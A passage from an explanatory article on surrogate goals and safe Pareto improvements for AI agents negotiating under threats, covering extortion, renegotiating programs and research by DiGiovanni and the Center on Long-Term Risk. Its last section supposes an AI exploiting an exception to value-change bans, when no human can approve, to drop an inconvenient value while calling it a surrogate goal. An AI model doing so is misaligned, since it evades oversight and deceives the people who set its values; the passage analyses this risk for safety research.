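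A surrogate threat may also lack some of the advantages the real one gives the threatener. A punch can stop a man from fighting back by knocking him out, which a tap on the chest can't do. Threatening one person can also put pressure on a whole family. If each relative's agent had a different surrogate goal, a kidnapper might prefer to threaten the person they all loved. Baumann thought people with overlapping concerns would need matching surrogate goals, but he did not know how they would agree on them.

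The scheme also works only if the extortionist has no other reason to do the harm. Hannibal could sell his Roman prisoners if the Senate refused to ransom them, so he would have gained nothing by burning silver instead.

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that an owner could steer extortionists towards the surrogate by making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats. The agent would then concede less when real harm is at stake, which could leave the owner worse off if an extortionist ignored the surrogate goal. If Bob's agent gave in to threats of advertisements only 60% of the time and Alice kept making them, his average loss would rise from $580 to $640.

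### The temptation to bargain harder

Once Alice threatens only to burn money, Bob would gain by secretly telling his agent to refuse every time. He would lose nothing, and she would lose $100 with each threat. But if she suspected this, she would go back to threatening advertisements. If his agent still refused every time, Bob would lose $1,000 per threat, compared with $580 before he adopted the surrogate goal.

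This could happen without Bob planning it. Businesses whose agents happened to be stubborn would do better as long as extortionists were burning money, and others might copy them without knowing why they did well. Alice might likewise demand more if a failed negotiation now did her less harm. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Margaret Thatcher had a similar worry about kidnap insurance.

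The Center expects people to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if accepting it does not encourage the other side to demand more. It considers two ways to define this condition:

- **Participation independence:** an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side would not take part.

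Suppose an agent demands 60% of a disputed resource whether or not its rival takes part, and so satisfies participation independence. If it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the rival would stay out, then the hope of a less damaging conflict has raised its demand, and it fails foreknowledge independence. Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary.

The stricter condition would make timing important. If Bob decides how tough his agent should be after learning that failed negotiations won't harm him, he has good reason to make it tough. If he adopts the surrogate goal first and leaves later bargaining decisions to the agent, it will make them while caring as much about avoiding burned money as Bob cares about avoiding real harm. This gives the agent more authority, but that is less dangerous than giving it to an indifferent delegate, because a surrogate goal leaves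 the agent's concern for the hostage intact.

### When both sides would accept

A scheme that would benefit everyone may still fail if each side fears what the other will do. An owner might worry that a rival will accept the scheme and then bargain harder, or stay out of it and bargain harder against those who have joined. The two sides might also insist on different schemes, which would create a new conflict.

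*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives conditions under which these worries disappear. In its example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. One owner values the first time slot at 3 and the second at 1, and the other values them at 1 and 3. A third slot is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite slot, no meeting takes place and both owners get nothing.

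The proposed solution is a program that bargains as it normally would, then checks whether the result is wasteful. If it is, and the other program will make the same change, both switch to a better outcome, such as the third slot. Neither owner risks anything by agreeing to this, because 1 is what each would have got by giving way completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each player does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate up to this point.

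These assumptions are demanding. The programs must be able to read each other's code, the players must choose them independently, and the players must believe that others will not punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to know what happens when one side commits first, or when an AI cannot verify how another would have behaved in different circumstances. It suggests that surrogate goals might make verification easier, because the other side might need to check only that the owner has changed the agent's goal and handed all the bargaining to the agent.

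The timing of commitments can also cause failure. Suppose two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of something, and each takes a while to see what the other has done. Both may commit before discovering that their demands add up to 120%.

### A ban on changing an AI's values

AI developers have good reason to forbid a system from changing its own values, since it might stop pursuing what people want. But the Center on Long-Term Risk warns that a strict ban could rule out surrogate goals. In its example, developers let an AI change its values only with human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve a change, the surviving AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, even to prevent further harm.

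The Center proposes an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult any humans, and thinks this would add very little risk. But in exactly those situations, nobody could check whether the AI was using the exception honestly. An AI that wanted to drop an inconvenient value might describe the change as a surrogate goal, or mistake it for one.

Developers can avoid most of this danger by choosing the surrogate goal themselves and testing it before they release the system. They may not need to change the system's values. The Center notes that an agent only has to be as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible real one, and the three-step method produces this behaviour with instructions alone. A ban only on changing values would allow this method, but a rule against conceding to threats that do the owner no harm would prohibit it.
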